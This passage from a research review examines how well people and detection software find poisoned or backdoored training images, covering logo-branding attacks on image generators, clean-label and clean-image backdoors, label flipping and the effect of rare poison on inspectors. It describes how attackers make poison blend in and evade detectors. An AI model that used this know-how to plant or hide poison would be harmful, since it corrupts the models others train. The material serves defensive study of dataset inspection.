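**Inattentive participants can make an attack seem invisible.** Liu, Li and colleagues first planned to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid $0.50 per questionnaire and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. To check for attention, each of the 200 questionnaires included two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of the identical pairs different, and about half of the completely different pairs too. They were evidently clicking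 at random, so the researchers stopped using the site. Without the check, the same answers could have been mistaken for proof that nobody can see any of the 20 attacks.

A careful test therefore includes some poisoned images that any attentive participant would catch. Nguyen and Tran's test included older attacks, and the high detection rates for these show that participants were paying attention. The InvLBA paper reports no such comparison, so its result could mean either that the trigger was invisible or that the participants were careless.

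The participants must also know what they are looking for. People who don't suspect tampering may mistake a visible flaw for poor photography and pass the picture, which would show only that the attack goes unnoticed at a casual glance. The two results for WaNet suggest that an attack is much harder to hide from people who are told what type of alteration to look for than from people who are asked to report anything suspicious.

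### Logos hidden in an image generator's training data

An alteration can also go unnoticed because it looks like part of the scene. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues poison the training data of image generators by adding a company's logo to ordinary pictures, for example on a backpack or a chair, while leaving the captions unchanged. A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts adding the logo to its own, even when users don't ask for it.

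To place the logo, the attackers had a diffusion model make repeated small edits to the picture until a logo appeared somewhere. They treated that spot as the most natural position and redrew the logo there in the picture's own style. They preferred visually complex pictures and dropped those where the logo kept looking wrong, such as those of smooth snow fields.

Participants in the human test acted as someone choosing training data. Jang and colleagues warned them that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures, then showed them 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals. Participants saw each picture with its caption, one at a time, and accepted or rejected it and gave a reason. A poisoned picture counted as detected only if a participant gave "manipulated" as the reason for rejecting it. Participants detected few of the blended logos but easily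 detected logos of similar size pasted in at random positions.

The researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. It rejected slightly more of the poisoned pictures than people did, but it rejected almost as many originals as poisoned pictures, so its d′ was close to zero. This result shows only that GPT-4o could not distinguish the two from single pictures, and newer models might do better.

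The logos blended in well even though the poisoned pictures had low similarity scores. Their average PSNR was 24.8 dB in a collection of pictures made with the image generator Midjourney and 21.2 dB in a set of tarot cards. Noise with scores that low would be conspicuous. A logo on a backpack is less noticeable because people expect one there, even though it changes many pixels a great deal.

The attack can be detected because the same logo appears in many pictures. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked about the whole set, it could find the repeated logo, and after finding it in one picture it found it in others. Combining four pictures into one image often worked too, but it missed some poisoned pictures. They showed only a few examples and did not measure a detection rate. They also didn't test whether people do better with a page of pictures than with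 one at a time.

### When poison is rare

Poisoned images were common in these tests. They made up half of the images in the WaNet and Silent Branding tests and a fifth in the InvLBA test, and nine out of ten side-by-side pairs in *Hide and Seek* contained an altered image. In scraped data, one image in a thousand or fewer might be poisoned.

A flag is less likely to be correct when fewer pictures are poisoned, even if the inspector performs just as well. The students with clean samples flagged 62.2% of altered pictures and 12.46% of clean ones. If half of the pictures are poisoned, 83% of their flags are correct. At the same rates, in a set of 100,000 pictures with 100 poisoned ones, they would flag about 62 poisoned pictures and 12,400 clean ones. Somebody would have to check all of these flags, and only one in 200 would be correct.

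Inspectors will probably miss a larger share of poisoned images when those images are rare. Psychologists have studied this problem because airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts breast cancer screening in North America, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, with standard laboratory searches, where half of the trials contain a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with artificial baggage in which the share of missed targets quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more when targets are rare.

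*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare, appearing in 1% to 30% of trials, with their performance when targets appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, and their criterion became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change, with an average difference of 0.13 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.37).

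A stricter criterion can greatly reduce detection. If the students with clean samples kept their d′ of 1.5 but flagged only 2% of clean pictures, their detection rate would fall from 62% to about 28%. In the set of 100,000, they would catch about 28 poisoned pictures and flag about 2,000 clean ones.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts much more when people learn after every trial whether they were right, probably because repeatedly being right that nothing is there teaches them to expect nothing. People who inspect training data seldom get such feedback. Without it, the shift is smaller, and in some experiments where people sort items into categories, it reverses. As one category becomes rarer, people broaden it to include items they would earlier have left out. An inspector who rarely sees poisoned images might therefore start to judge clean ones as poisoned, which would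 increase false alarms instead of misses.

So the detection rate in a test where poisoned images are common predicts the rate in practice poorly, and d′ predicts it better. Even this is an extrapolation, because the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical scans, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters rather than poisoned images. The rare targets mostly appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few studies went below 1%. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so the average shift may be too high. Participants also knew what their target looked like, but someone searching for an unknown kind of poison would not.

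Boredom is another problem. At the students' pace of about three seconds per picture, checking 100,000 pictures would take more than 90 hours. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one group of researchers tried, including working in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that raised detection was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also raised false alarms. A data owner could imitate these bursts by mixing known poisoned images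 into an inspector's work, although that trains the inspector to look for kinds of poison the owner already knows.

Rarity does less to hide poisoned images when an attack needs many of them. When Jang and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the Midjourney pictures, the logo appeared in only 10.5% of the trained generator's pictures, so an attacker who wants the logo to appear often has to include a great many poisoned pictures that an inspector could see. Backdoors and targeted attacks can work with far fewer.

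Testing people at realistic poisoning rates would take a very large number of judgements, as an experiment with text illustrates. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) hid one poisoned sentence among 99 clean ones and asked six doctoral students in machine learning, all of whom had read the paper, to find anything poisoned. Two found it, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 4% to 78%. Xue and colleagues draw no conclusion from so few people. They also note that one sentence in 100 is far too high a rate, since their attack uses 50 poisoned sentences in a training set of more than 67,000. They say a realistic test would hide the poison in the full set and count false alarms as well as detections. Participants would then have to read about 1,350 sentences for every poisoned one. Collecting 1,000 judgements of poisoned items, as Nguyen and Tran did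 for WaNet, would take more than 1.3 million judgements in all.

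## What the label adds to inspection

No inspector can find a perfectly generated poisoned image by studying images alone. Suppose PoiCGAN's generator has reached its optimum, so that its scratches have the same distribution as photographs of real scratches. Any rule for flagging images, whether a person or a program applies it, amounts to a set $A$ of images that it would flag. Its detection rate on the generated scratches is

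$$\int_A p_g(x)\,dx = \int_A p_s(x)\,dx$$

and the right-hand side is its false alarm rate on clean scratches. The two rates are equal for every possible rule, so d′ is 0, and neither sharper eyes nor more reference images can change that. The same holds for label flipping, whose images are real photographs.

With the label, the inspector can make a different comparison. Among the samples labelled "pitted surface", the clean ones show pitting and the poisoned ones show scratches. Let $\pi$ be the share of these samples that are poisoned. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sample with image $x$ and label $t$ is poisoned are

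$$\frac{P(\text{poison} \mid x,t)}{P(\text{clean} \mid x,t)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid s)}{p(x \mid t)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the evidence the image provides. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson shows that flagging the samples with the highest ratios catches the most poison at any false alarm rate.

The ratio is very large for an airplane labelled "frog" and close to 1 where two classes look alike. Suppose that two classes differ in only one feature, which follows a bell curve of the same width in both, with the centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The best possible inspector then has a d′ of $d$. If this inspector wrongly flags 10% of clean samples, the detection rate is 99.7% for $d = 4$, 39% for $d = 1$ and 10% for $d = 0$. pGAN's hybrids of two classes have a ratio near 1, so their labels do little to help an inspector detect them.

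Clean-label poison doesn't provide this evidence, because its labels are correct. When an altered picture of pitting is labelled "pitted surface", only traces of the alteration can raise the ratio.

The share $\pi$ can be much higher within one label than in the whole set. In the running example, a dishonest participant relabels all 100 scratches as pitting, and the set also has about 100 genuine pictures of pitting. This poisons 10% of the whole set but about half of the samples labelled "pitted surface". An inspector who goes through the set one label at a time will see that about half the pictures under this label show scratches.

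### Honest mistakes

Some clean samples labelled "pitted surface" may also show scratches, because whoever labelled them made a mistake. If these make up a share $\eta$ of the clean samples with that label, the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{p(x \mid s)}{(1-\eta)\,p(x \mid t) + \eta\,p(x \mid s)} \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

However obvious the scratch is, a mismatch between image and label can be at most $1/\eta$ times as common among poisoned samples as among unpoisoned ones, where $\eta$ is the share of unpoisoned samples mislabelled by honest mistake. If that share is 3%, the limit is about 33. Suppose 10,000 samples are labelled "pitted surface" and 1% of them are poisoned. They include 100 poisoned scratches and 297 scratches mislabelled by honest mistake, so a clear mismatch is poison about 25% of the time.

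An inspector who doesn't know which class the attacker is using has to suspect every wrong label, so $\eta$ becomes the total rate of label errors. This rate varies widely between datasets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, leaves out pictures with uncertain annotations and puts the rate at 11.1%. An older relabelling of the same pictures gives a rate of 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of pictures. Guo gives an error rate of 0.8% for CIFAR-10's test pictures, each of which was classified by about 50 people.

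The table shows how often a clear mismatch would be poison if the inspector recognised every wrong label and never flagged a right one:

| Share of samples poisoned | 0.8% honest errors | 3% honest errors | 11.1% honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 79% | 50% |
| 1% | 56% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 3% | 0.9% |

These error rates come from validation and test pictures, not the training pictures an attacker poisons. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training labels and note that its training and validation pictures differ in distribution.

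A label can also look wrong when it is right. A third of ImageNet's validation pictures show objects from more than one class. One picture correctly labeled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a phone and a T-shirt. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually comes from the search query that found the picture, and often doesn't name the most prominent object. Guo looked at 1,892 pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, but 26% had a right label and showed several objects. An inspector who looks only at the most prominent object would similarly mistake some correct labels for wrong ones.

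For the sample itself, it does not matter whether a wrong label is poison or an honest mistake, since the owner should correct it either way. A generated scratch with its label corrected to "scratches" is an ordinary training picture. A correctly relabelled picture with a backdoor trigger no longer trains the model to connect the trigger with the attacker's class.

The cause of a wrong label still matters for what the owner does next. A supplier who has planted mislabelled poison may also have planted clean-label poison, which correcting labels would leave in place. Honest errors also make the poison harder to find. Zeng and colleagues cite backdoors that need only 0.01% poison, or 100 images in a million. At ImageNet's error rate, a million images would also contain about 111,000 honest errors, and an owner who corrected half of all the wrong labels would still leave about 50 of the 100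 poisoned images.

### How well people do when they see the label

Zeng and colleagues measured how well people can spot poisoned samples when they can see the labels. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with a different attack and 100 poisoned samples. The set size and the number of poisoned samples match the running example. The poisoned samples were in the same positions in every set, so the choice of pictures could not favour one attack over another.

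Forty-eight professional labellers from three data-labelling companies inspected the sets of pictures. Three labellers inspected each set, and none inspected more than one. A web page showed each picture with its label, and the labellers had to decide whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

One of the attacks changed only labels, giving each poisoned image the label of another class chosen at random. Five changed only images, including label-consistent backdoors, hidden triggers and three versions of the Narcissus backdoor. The other ten changed both, using triggers such as pasted patches, blended-in noise and WaNet's image warping.

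The labellers flagged 9.13% of the clean samples. The table uses this average false alarm rate for all three kinds of attack to calculate d′ and the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct:

| What the attack changed | Poison caught | d′ | Precision with 100 poisoned samples in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 91.67% | 2.7 | 53% |
| Label and image | 89.2% | 2.6 | 52% |
| Image only | under 14% | under 0.3 | under 15% |

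The labellers would flag about 92 poisoned samples and 82 clean ones for label flips, but at most 14 poisoned samples and the same 82 clean ones for image-only poison. Random selection would have a precision of 10%, so the labellers did at best slightly better than chance on image-only poison. Zeng and colleagues also describe their performance as close to guessing.

The attacks that changed both label and image were about as easy to catch as plain label flips, because even a well-hidden trigger does little to disguise a wrong label, such as "truck" on a picture of a frog. In *Hide and Seek*, where people saw no labels, students without the original picture caught between 18% and 33% of WaNet's images. Zeng and colleagues don't give a separate rate for WaNet, but it was one of the ten attacks with an average detection rate of 89.2%.

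Precision falls sharply when poison is rare. With 50 label flips in 50,000 samples, people working at the same rates would catch about 46 and flag about 4,560 clean samples, so only 1% of their flags would be correct.

Most of those false alarms would be the inspectors' own errors. If CIFAR-10's training labels are as accurate as its test labels, only about seven of the 900 clean samples in each of Zeng and colleagues' sets were mislabelled by accident, far fewer than the 82 that a typical labeller flagged. An inspector who made no errors would flag the 50 flipped labels in 50,000 along with about 400 accidental mislabellings, for a precision of 11%.

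Having several people check each sample should therefore help. If three people judged independently at these rates and an owner acted only when at least two flagged a sample, the detection rate for flips would rise to 98% and the false alarm rate would fall to 2.3%. The precision for 50 flips in 50,000 would then be about 4%. Real inspectors would gain less, because they tend to misjudge the same blurry pictures. Zeng and colleagues had three people inspect each set and reported the averages and standard deviations, but not how often the three made the same mistakes, so their study can't show how much smaller the gain would be.

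The researchers wanted to know whether the samples people pass could serve as the small trusted set that many defences need. After inspection, about 1% of the passed samples would still be poisoned if the attack flipped labels, and more than 9% if it changed only the images. In their tests, one poisoned sample among 100 trusted ones was enough to disable a detector that otherwise caught nearly all the poison.

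**Random flips are an easy test.** The 91.67% comes from three people judging one set, and equals 275 correct answers out of 300. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way if the answers are independent, and larger if the three people differ in skill. Zeng and colleagues did not test targeted flips, in which every poisoned picture moves from one chosen class to another. They argue that both kinds of flip should be equally hard for people, because people judge one sample at a time.

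A targeted label flip can be harder to spot than a random one. A random flip usually pairs dissimilar classes, such as frogs and trucks, while an attacker who chooses the pair can relabel cats as dogs, which are much easier to confuse in 32-by-32-pixel images. But a targeted attack repeats the same mislabelling, and somebody who has seen five cats labelled "dog" will look out for a sixth. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

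### Why the students noticed more clean-label poison

The labellers' poor results on image-only poison seem to contradict *Hide and Seek*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues found clean-label poison "highly detectable" with or without reference images. Both studies tested hidden triggers, so the choice of attacks can explain only part of the difference in results, but the studies also differ in several other ways.

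The students had to say whether a picture looked benign or suspicious, which directs attention to grain, smudges and odd colours. The labellers also had to check whether the picture matched its label. Someone concentrating on the label may accept a grainy picture labelled "frog" because it clearly shows a frog.

Some of the computer science students already knew about attacks on machine learning, while the labellers' usual work is naming what a picture shows. Each student judged 20 pictures and each labeller 1,000, so the labellers had far more time to get tired.

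Picture size may have mattered too. Liu, Li and colleagues enlarged small pictures to four times their original size, which makes noise easier to see, and included large ImageNet photographs. Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and call the effect of resolution an open question. But larger pictures don't always help an inspector, because fine detail can mask noise.

The labellers caught less than 14% of the image-only poison because they were worse than the students at telling it from clean pictures. Poison was also rarer in their task. Only a tenth of their samples were poisoned, while nine out of ten of the students' side-by-side pairs contained an altered picture. But rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to flag, and the labellers were not much more reluctant than the students. They flagged 9.13% of clean samples, compared with 12.46% for students who had clean examples to look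 at. If those students had lowered their false alarm rate to 9.13% and kept their average d′ of 1.5, they would still have caught about 57% of the altered pictures.

Noise strong enough to teach a model a firm rule is often visible. Newer attacks may avoid this problem. In the human test in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, people who knew about typical triggers did no better than chance at spotting poisoned pictures, even though one in five was poisoned. Labels would not have helped them, since all were correct.

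The two studies are therefore compatible, since people can often see strong clean-label alterations when they look for tampering but mostly overlook them when they are also checking labels. No experiment has varied the question, the workload and the picture size one at a time. Until one does, an owner would be wise to have inspectors check for wrong labels and for tampering in separate passes.

### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

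In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes labels and leaves every training picture alone, the reverse of clean-label poison. A company is exposed to this attack when it collects its own pictures but pays an outside firm to label them. Comparing each picture with its original, the most powerful test in *Hide and Seek*, would not detect the attack.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dishonest labeller who assigns the same wrong label to every picture taken on a cloudy day. A model trained on those pictures may learn that clouds mean that class, which makes clouds the trigger. The attacker can later use a photograph that already has the chosen feature, or slightly alter one to add it. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, 5% of the training pictures had the chosen feature. Photographs that naturally had it triggered the backdoor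 90% of the time, and photographs altered to add it did so 48% of the time.

A clean-image backdoor, in which the attacker changes only labels, lowers the model's accuracy in a way that an ordinary backdoor avoids. Some unaltered test pictures also contain the feature that triggers the backdoor, and the model misclassifies them. The more training pictures the attacker relabels, the more of these errors the model makes. Xu, Yang and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2026) by using a GAN to find a natural feature that models learn easily and that has little to do with the classes. Across six datasets, their attack succeeded 92.1% of the time on average with 0.5% of the labels changed, and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. An older method changed 10% of the labels, succeeded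 about half the time and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. On CIFAR-10, a labeller with access to only a tenth of the training set could still achieve a 90.3% success rate.

Xu and colleagues also report that their attack stays close to clean data on seven measures of image quality and similarity. This is necessarily true of the training images, because the attack doesn't alter them. The measures don't show whether a person reading the labels would notice the attack, and neither paper tested people. Software that looks for labels to which a model assigns low probability fails against this attack, because the wrong labels follow a pattern that the model learns to predict with high confidence. A person hasn't been trained on the poisoned labels, so a cat labelled "horse" should look as wrong to them as any other mislabelled image.

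Rong and colleagues' attack gives pictures from many different classes the same wrong label, which was "frog" in their experiments. They argue that the wrong labels are "extremely difficult for the defenders to notice" because the pictures come from so many classes, but anyone who looked through the pictures labelled "frog" would see them. Of the 2,500 training pictures with the chosen feature, about 250 would already be frogs, so the attacker relabels about 2,250. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 real frogs, so 31% of the pictures labelled "frog" would show something else.

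The pattern is fainter but still present at the lower rate in Xu and colleagues' attack. Relabelling 0.5% of CIFAR-10 puts about 250 wrong pictures into one class, where they make up nearly 5% of the samples. Suppose someone checks 200 samples from every class and makes no mistakes. If 0.8% of the labels are honest errors, the checker would find about 11 wrong labels in the target class and one or two in each of the other nine.

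If the checkers made errors as often as the labellers in Zeng and colleagues' study, the contrast would be much weaker, with about 26 flags in the target class and 18 in each of the others. Counts like these vary by about four by chance, and with ten classes, one of the clean ones could easily have a high count. The owner would need a second person to check the flagged samples before drawing any conclusion, and neither checker should come from the firm that supplied the labels.

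### Scores that leave out the label

A similarity score that uses only images cannot detect wrong labels, and neither can a person who sees only the images. For example, an image generator might draw cats when asked for dogs and dogs when asked for cats. If someone asks it for equal numbers of each, the combined pictures form the same collection that a correct generator would produce. Any score computed from the images in the whole collection, including FID, will be the same for both generators, even though every picture from the faulty one has the wrong label.

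In August 2026, Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied a partial version of this. The victims in their work are participants who jointly train a conditional GAN. Dishonest participants relabel their source-class pictures as the target class. If $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of the two classes, the generator learns to draw

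$$\tilde{P}_t = (1-\beta)\,P_t + \beta\,P_s$$

when asked for the target class. The strength of the attack, $\beta$, is the share of source-class pictures in this mixture. It grows with the number of dishonest participants and with the weight they give to the relabelled pictures in their own training.

Shah and Ghosh measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as samples from $P$ become easier to tell from samples of $Q$. For small $\beta$ they derive

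$$KL(P_s \,\|\, \tilde{P}_t) \approx KL(P_s \,\|\, P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2$$

$$KL(P_t \,\|\, \tilde{P}_t) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far apart the two classes are. They treat the first line as the damage, since it shows the target class moving towards the source class. The second line is how far the target class has moved from what it should be, which a defender might notice. When $\beta$ is small, $\beta^2$ is much smaller, so they conclude that the attack does its damage faster than it becomes visible.

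The derivation assumes that the ratio between the two classes' distributions is bounded, so the classes must overlap. If no picture could belong to both, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the second formula fails. The exact value is then $-\log(1-\beta)$, which is about $\beta$ for small $\beta$, so the visible change grows in proportion to the strength of the attack. As before, the attack is harder to detect when the classes look alike than when they are distinct.

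They chose similar-looking pairs, but their measurements fit the second formula only loosely. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, five dishonest participants out of 50 raised the target class's divergence from 0.38 to 39.87 with plain label flipping, a huge jump for a $\beta$ of 0.09. When the dishonest participants also gave their relabelled pictures extra weight, doubling $\beta$ from 0.33 to 0.67 raised the divergence from 33 to 41, while the formula predicts a fourfold increase. The approximation holds only for small $\beta$, so the second mismatch is less surprising than the first.

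The FID results make their point better. These are the scores without an attack and at the highest strength they tested, a $\beta$ of 0.83:

| Dataset and attack | FID, all classes together | FID, target class only |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, 3 drawn for "2" | 28.4 → 30.1 | 31.7 → 89.4 |
| MNIST, 3 drawn for "8" | 9.1 → 10.0 | 10.3 → 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, cat drawn for "dog" | 52.6 → 56.0 | 58.4 → 149.2 |

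The scores for all classes together rose by 6% to 10%, which a developer could attribute to an unlucky training run. The target class's scores rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times their starting values. Even at a $\beta$ of 0.33, the score for CIFAR-10's dog class rose from 58.4 to 84.1.

The target-class score compares the pictures drawn for one label with real pictures of that class, so it doesn't depend on which source class the attacker chose. A defender would need only one score per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and 62 for FEMNIST. This answers Shah and Ghosh's objection that a defender could not make much use of the method because the attacker can choose any pair of classes and there are too many pairs to monitor. It would be harder to get a trusted set of correctly labelled pictures of every class, large enough to give a steady FID.

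### Classes that only experts can tell apart

All of this assumes that the inspector can see the difference between the classes. An inspector works with what they notice in a picture, $\phi(x)$, so the relevant ratio is $p(\phi(x) \mid s)/p(\phi(x) \mid t)$. It may be large for a metallurgist looking at crazing labelled "pitted surface", but it is close to 1 for a layman who sees only rough grey metal in both classes, so the label tells the layman almost nothing more.

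Honest errors make this worse, because the people who labelled the pictures had the same difficulty. If a fifth of the clean samples with a certain label really belong to its look-alike class, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, even for an expert who recognises every picture. If 1% of the samples with that label are poisoned, fewer than 5% of the mismatches the expert finds will be poison. When an attacker relabels pictures between two such classes, laymen miss the changes and experts find them among many honest mistakes.

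Asking more laymen is a poor substitute for asking an expert, because a majority vote removes random mistakes but not a confusion that everybody shares. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine distinctions between classes, one expert's label is better than the average of ten labels from untrained workers. None of their seven annotators was an expert in such classes. They grouped similar classes together, studied each group before labelling it, and used iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs of plants and animals. An owner could give inspectors the same kind of help by putting verified pictures of both classes beside each suspect image.

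The picture alone isn't always enough to confirm a label. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper". To non-specialists, this snake looks nearly identical to the American sidewinder, because the two species evolved similar bodies separately. The annotators thought the photograph showed a sidewinder and confirmed this by searching online for other copies, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A steel manufacturer could similarly check a doubtful picture against its record of the steel strip and the camera that took the picture. A generated image of a scratch would have no such record.

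## What software detects when people do not, and the reverse

A program may easily find an alteration that people overlook, and may pass a patch that anyone would notice. People look at what a picture shows. A detector calculates a few measurements from the picture, its label or a trained model, and misses any poison that leaves those measurements normal. Detectors also differ in what the owner has to supply:

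| What the detector measures | Needs labels | Needs known clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels and frequencies | No | Usually |
| A trained network's features | Usually | Sometimes |
| Training loss | Yes | Sometimes |
| Agreement between image and label | Yes | Sometimes |

### Pixels and frequencies

Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from gradual changes in brightness to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. A frequency detector measures the strength of each pattern in a picture and flags the picture if those strengths differ from the normal range it learned from clean reference images.

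A Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each wave that makes up an image, can expose alterations too faint to see. Suppose an attacker raises and lowers the values of a grey 32-by-32 picture by 2 levels in a checkerboard pattern. The pattern is a single wave, so the changes at all 1,024 pixels add up in that wave's strength. If the transform is scaled to preserve the sum of squared values, the strength changes by $2\sqrt{1024} = 64$. If the values rose or fell by 2 at random instead, the strength of each wave would typically change by only about 2.

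Zeng and colleagues tested a frequency detector that uses 100 reference images. With clean references, it caught 99.95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with a pasted patch. When one of the 100 references was poisoned, the detector caught 3.11%, less than the 50% that deleting half of all samples at random would have caught. The detector had probably learned to treat the patch as normal.

An owner who collects reference samples by having people inspect the data runs a high risk of including poisoned ones. If 1% of the samples that pass inspection are poisoned, as the human study suggested for flipped labels, a random set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

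Detectors can also fail when they have clean images for reference. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same detector with a clean subset equal to 4% of the data. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of pictures with a pasted patch and flagged 19% of clean ones. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it caught 1.5% of the patched pictures and flagged 1.6% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

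### A trained network's features

Spectral filtering looks for poison in a network's features. The owner trains a network on the suspect data, calculates the features $f_i$ of every sample with a certain label, and finds the direction $v$ in which these features vary most. Each sample gets the score

$$s_i = \langle f_i - \mu,\, v\rangle^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the features. If the poisoned samples share a trigger, it should displace all of them in the same direction and give them the highest scores.

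However, the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the trigger. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, spectral filtering caught 60% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but also flagged 49% of clean ones. SPECTRE, a more refined version, caught between 8% and 97%, depending on the trigger.

These detectors have another weakness, which is that the network has already learned from the labels they are supposed to check. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* measures how much this matters, using FLIP, a clean-image backdoor that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels. The detector finds each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space and calculates the share of them whose labels differ from its own:

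$$d(i) = \frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ neighbours with a different label}}{k}$$

An image of a dog labelled "cat" should get a high score, because its neighbours should be mostly dogs, and most of those should be labelled "dog". But a network trained on the flipped labels learns to place such images among the cats, where the neighbours' labels match the false label.

The paper applies the same calculation to features from different networks. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the corresponding d′, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

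| Source of the features | AUROC, dogs relabelled as cats | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.2 |
| Public network that never saw these labels | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.995 | 3.6 |

With the public network, the detector improves from near chance to about the level of the professional labellers, who had a d′ of 2.7 on random label flips. The network trained on correct labels is included only for comparison, since an owner who had those labels wouldn't need a detector.

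A better detection score doesn't always lead to a safer model. Confident Learning, which finds label errors from a model's predicted probabilities, had a higher AUROC than the paper's best method on two of four pairs of classes. But on dogs and cats, a model retrained on the samples Confident Learning kept was still 2.6 times as vulnerable to the attack. AUROC is a single score over the whole set, so it doesn't measure how much harm the remaining poison will do.

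Detectors also differ in how much clean data they delete. For trucks relabelled as deer, SPECTRE stopped the attack but deleted 20% of every class. The paper's method, which compares each picture with the average features for each label, deleted 6% of the data and left a more accurate model with a lower attack success rate. On the three other pairs, about a quarter of the attack remained.

Features learned from poisoned data can still help software detect the poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. Poisoning 0.01% of its training data can plant a nearly perfect backdoor. They found that poisoned samples have far fewer close neighbours in CLIP's feature space than clean ones, so ordinary outlier detectors find them easily. Outlier filters had failed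 against pGAN, whose generator learned to make typical-looking digits.

Huang and colleagues also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a widely used collection of captioned web pictures. A popular public model had already learned it. Their method can check a collection of that size in 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

### Training loss

A classifier trained on clean data should give a wrong label a low probability, and therefore a high loss. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of their paper on label-consistent backdoors, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry used this as a simple filter against ordinary mislabelled backdoors. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, applied it to a training set with 100 poisoned samples, and looked at the 300 pictures whose labels it gave the lowest probability.

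More than 20 of the 300 pictures the filter selected were poisoned, and their labels were obviously wrong. The later version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives the size of the training set as 50,000, so 300 pictures chosen at random would have included fewer than one poisoned sample on average. A picture selected by the filter was therefore more than 30 times as likely to be poisoned as one chosen at random. The filter still missed almost 80 of the 100 poisoned samples, even though the classifier gave most of them a probability near zero. Many clean pictures must have scored just as low, which isn't surprising for a classifier trained on so few examples.

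Loss-Scan, another loss detector, uses the opposite rule. It briefly trains a model on the suspect data itself and treats samples with a *low* loss as suspicious. A trigger is easy to learn, so the model learns backdoored samples sooner than clean ones. Samples with flipped labels and no trigger are hard to learn and keep a high loss, so Loss-Scan treats them as clean. When Zeng and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of CIFAR-10's labels and had Loss-Scan pick the samples most likely to be clean, about 90% of its picks had flipped labels.

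*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) combines the two rules. It uses a ready-made CLIP model in place of a classifier trained on trusted data. It looks for mislabelled poison among the samples to whose labels CLIP assigns a low probability, and for clean-label poison among the samples that the suspect model predicts with unusual confidence. Neither search requires the owner to supply clean samples.

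### When random selection does better

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether five automated methods could pick a small trusted set out of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Each method had to choose the 100 samples it considered cleanest in every class. The attacks all targeted the dog class, and the table shows the percentage of clean samples among the 100 chosen for it:

| Attack | Random choice | Pixel average | Reconstructed average | Spectral filtering | Loss-Scan | Self-influence |
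|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
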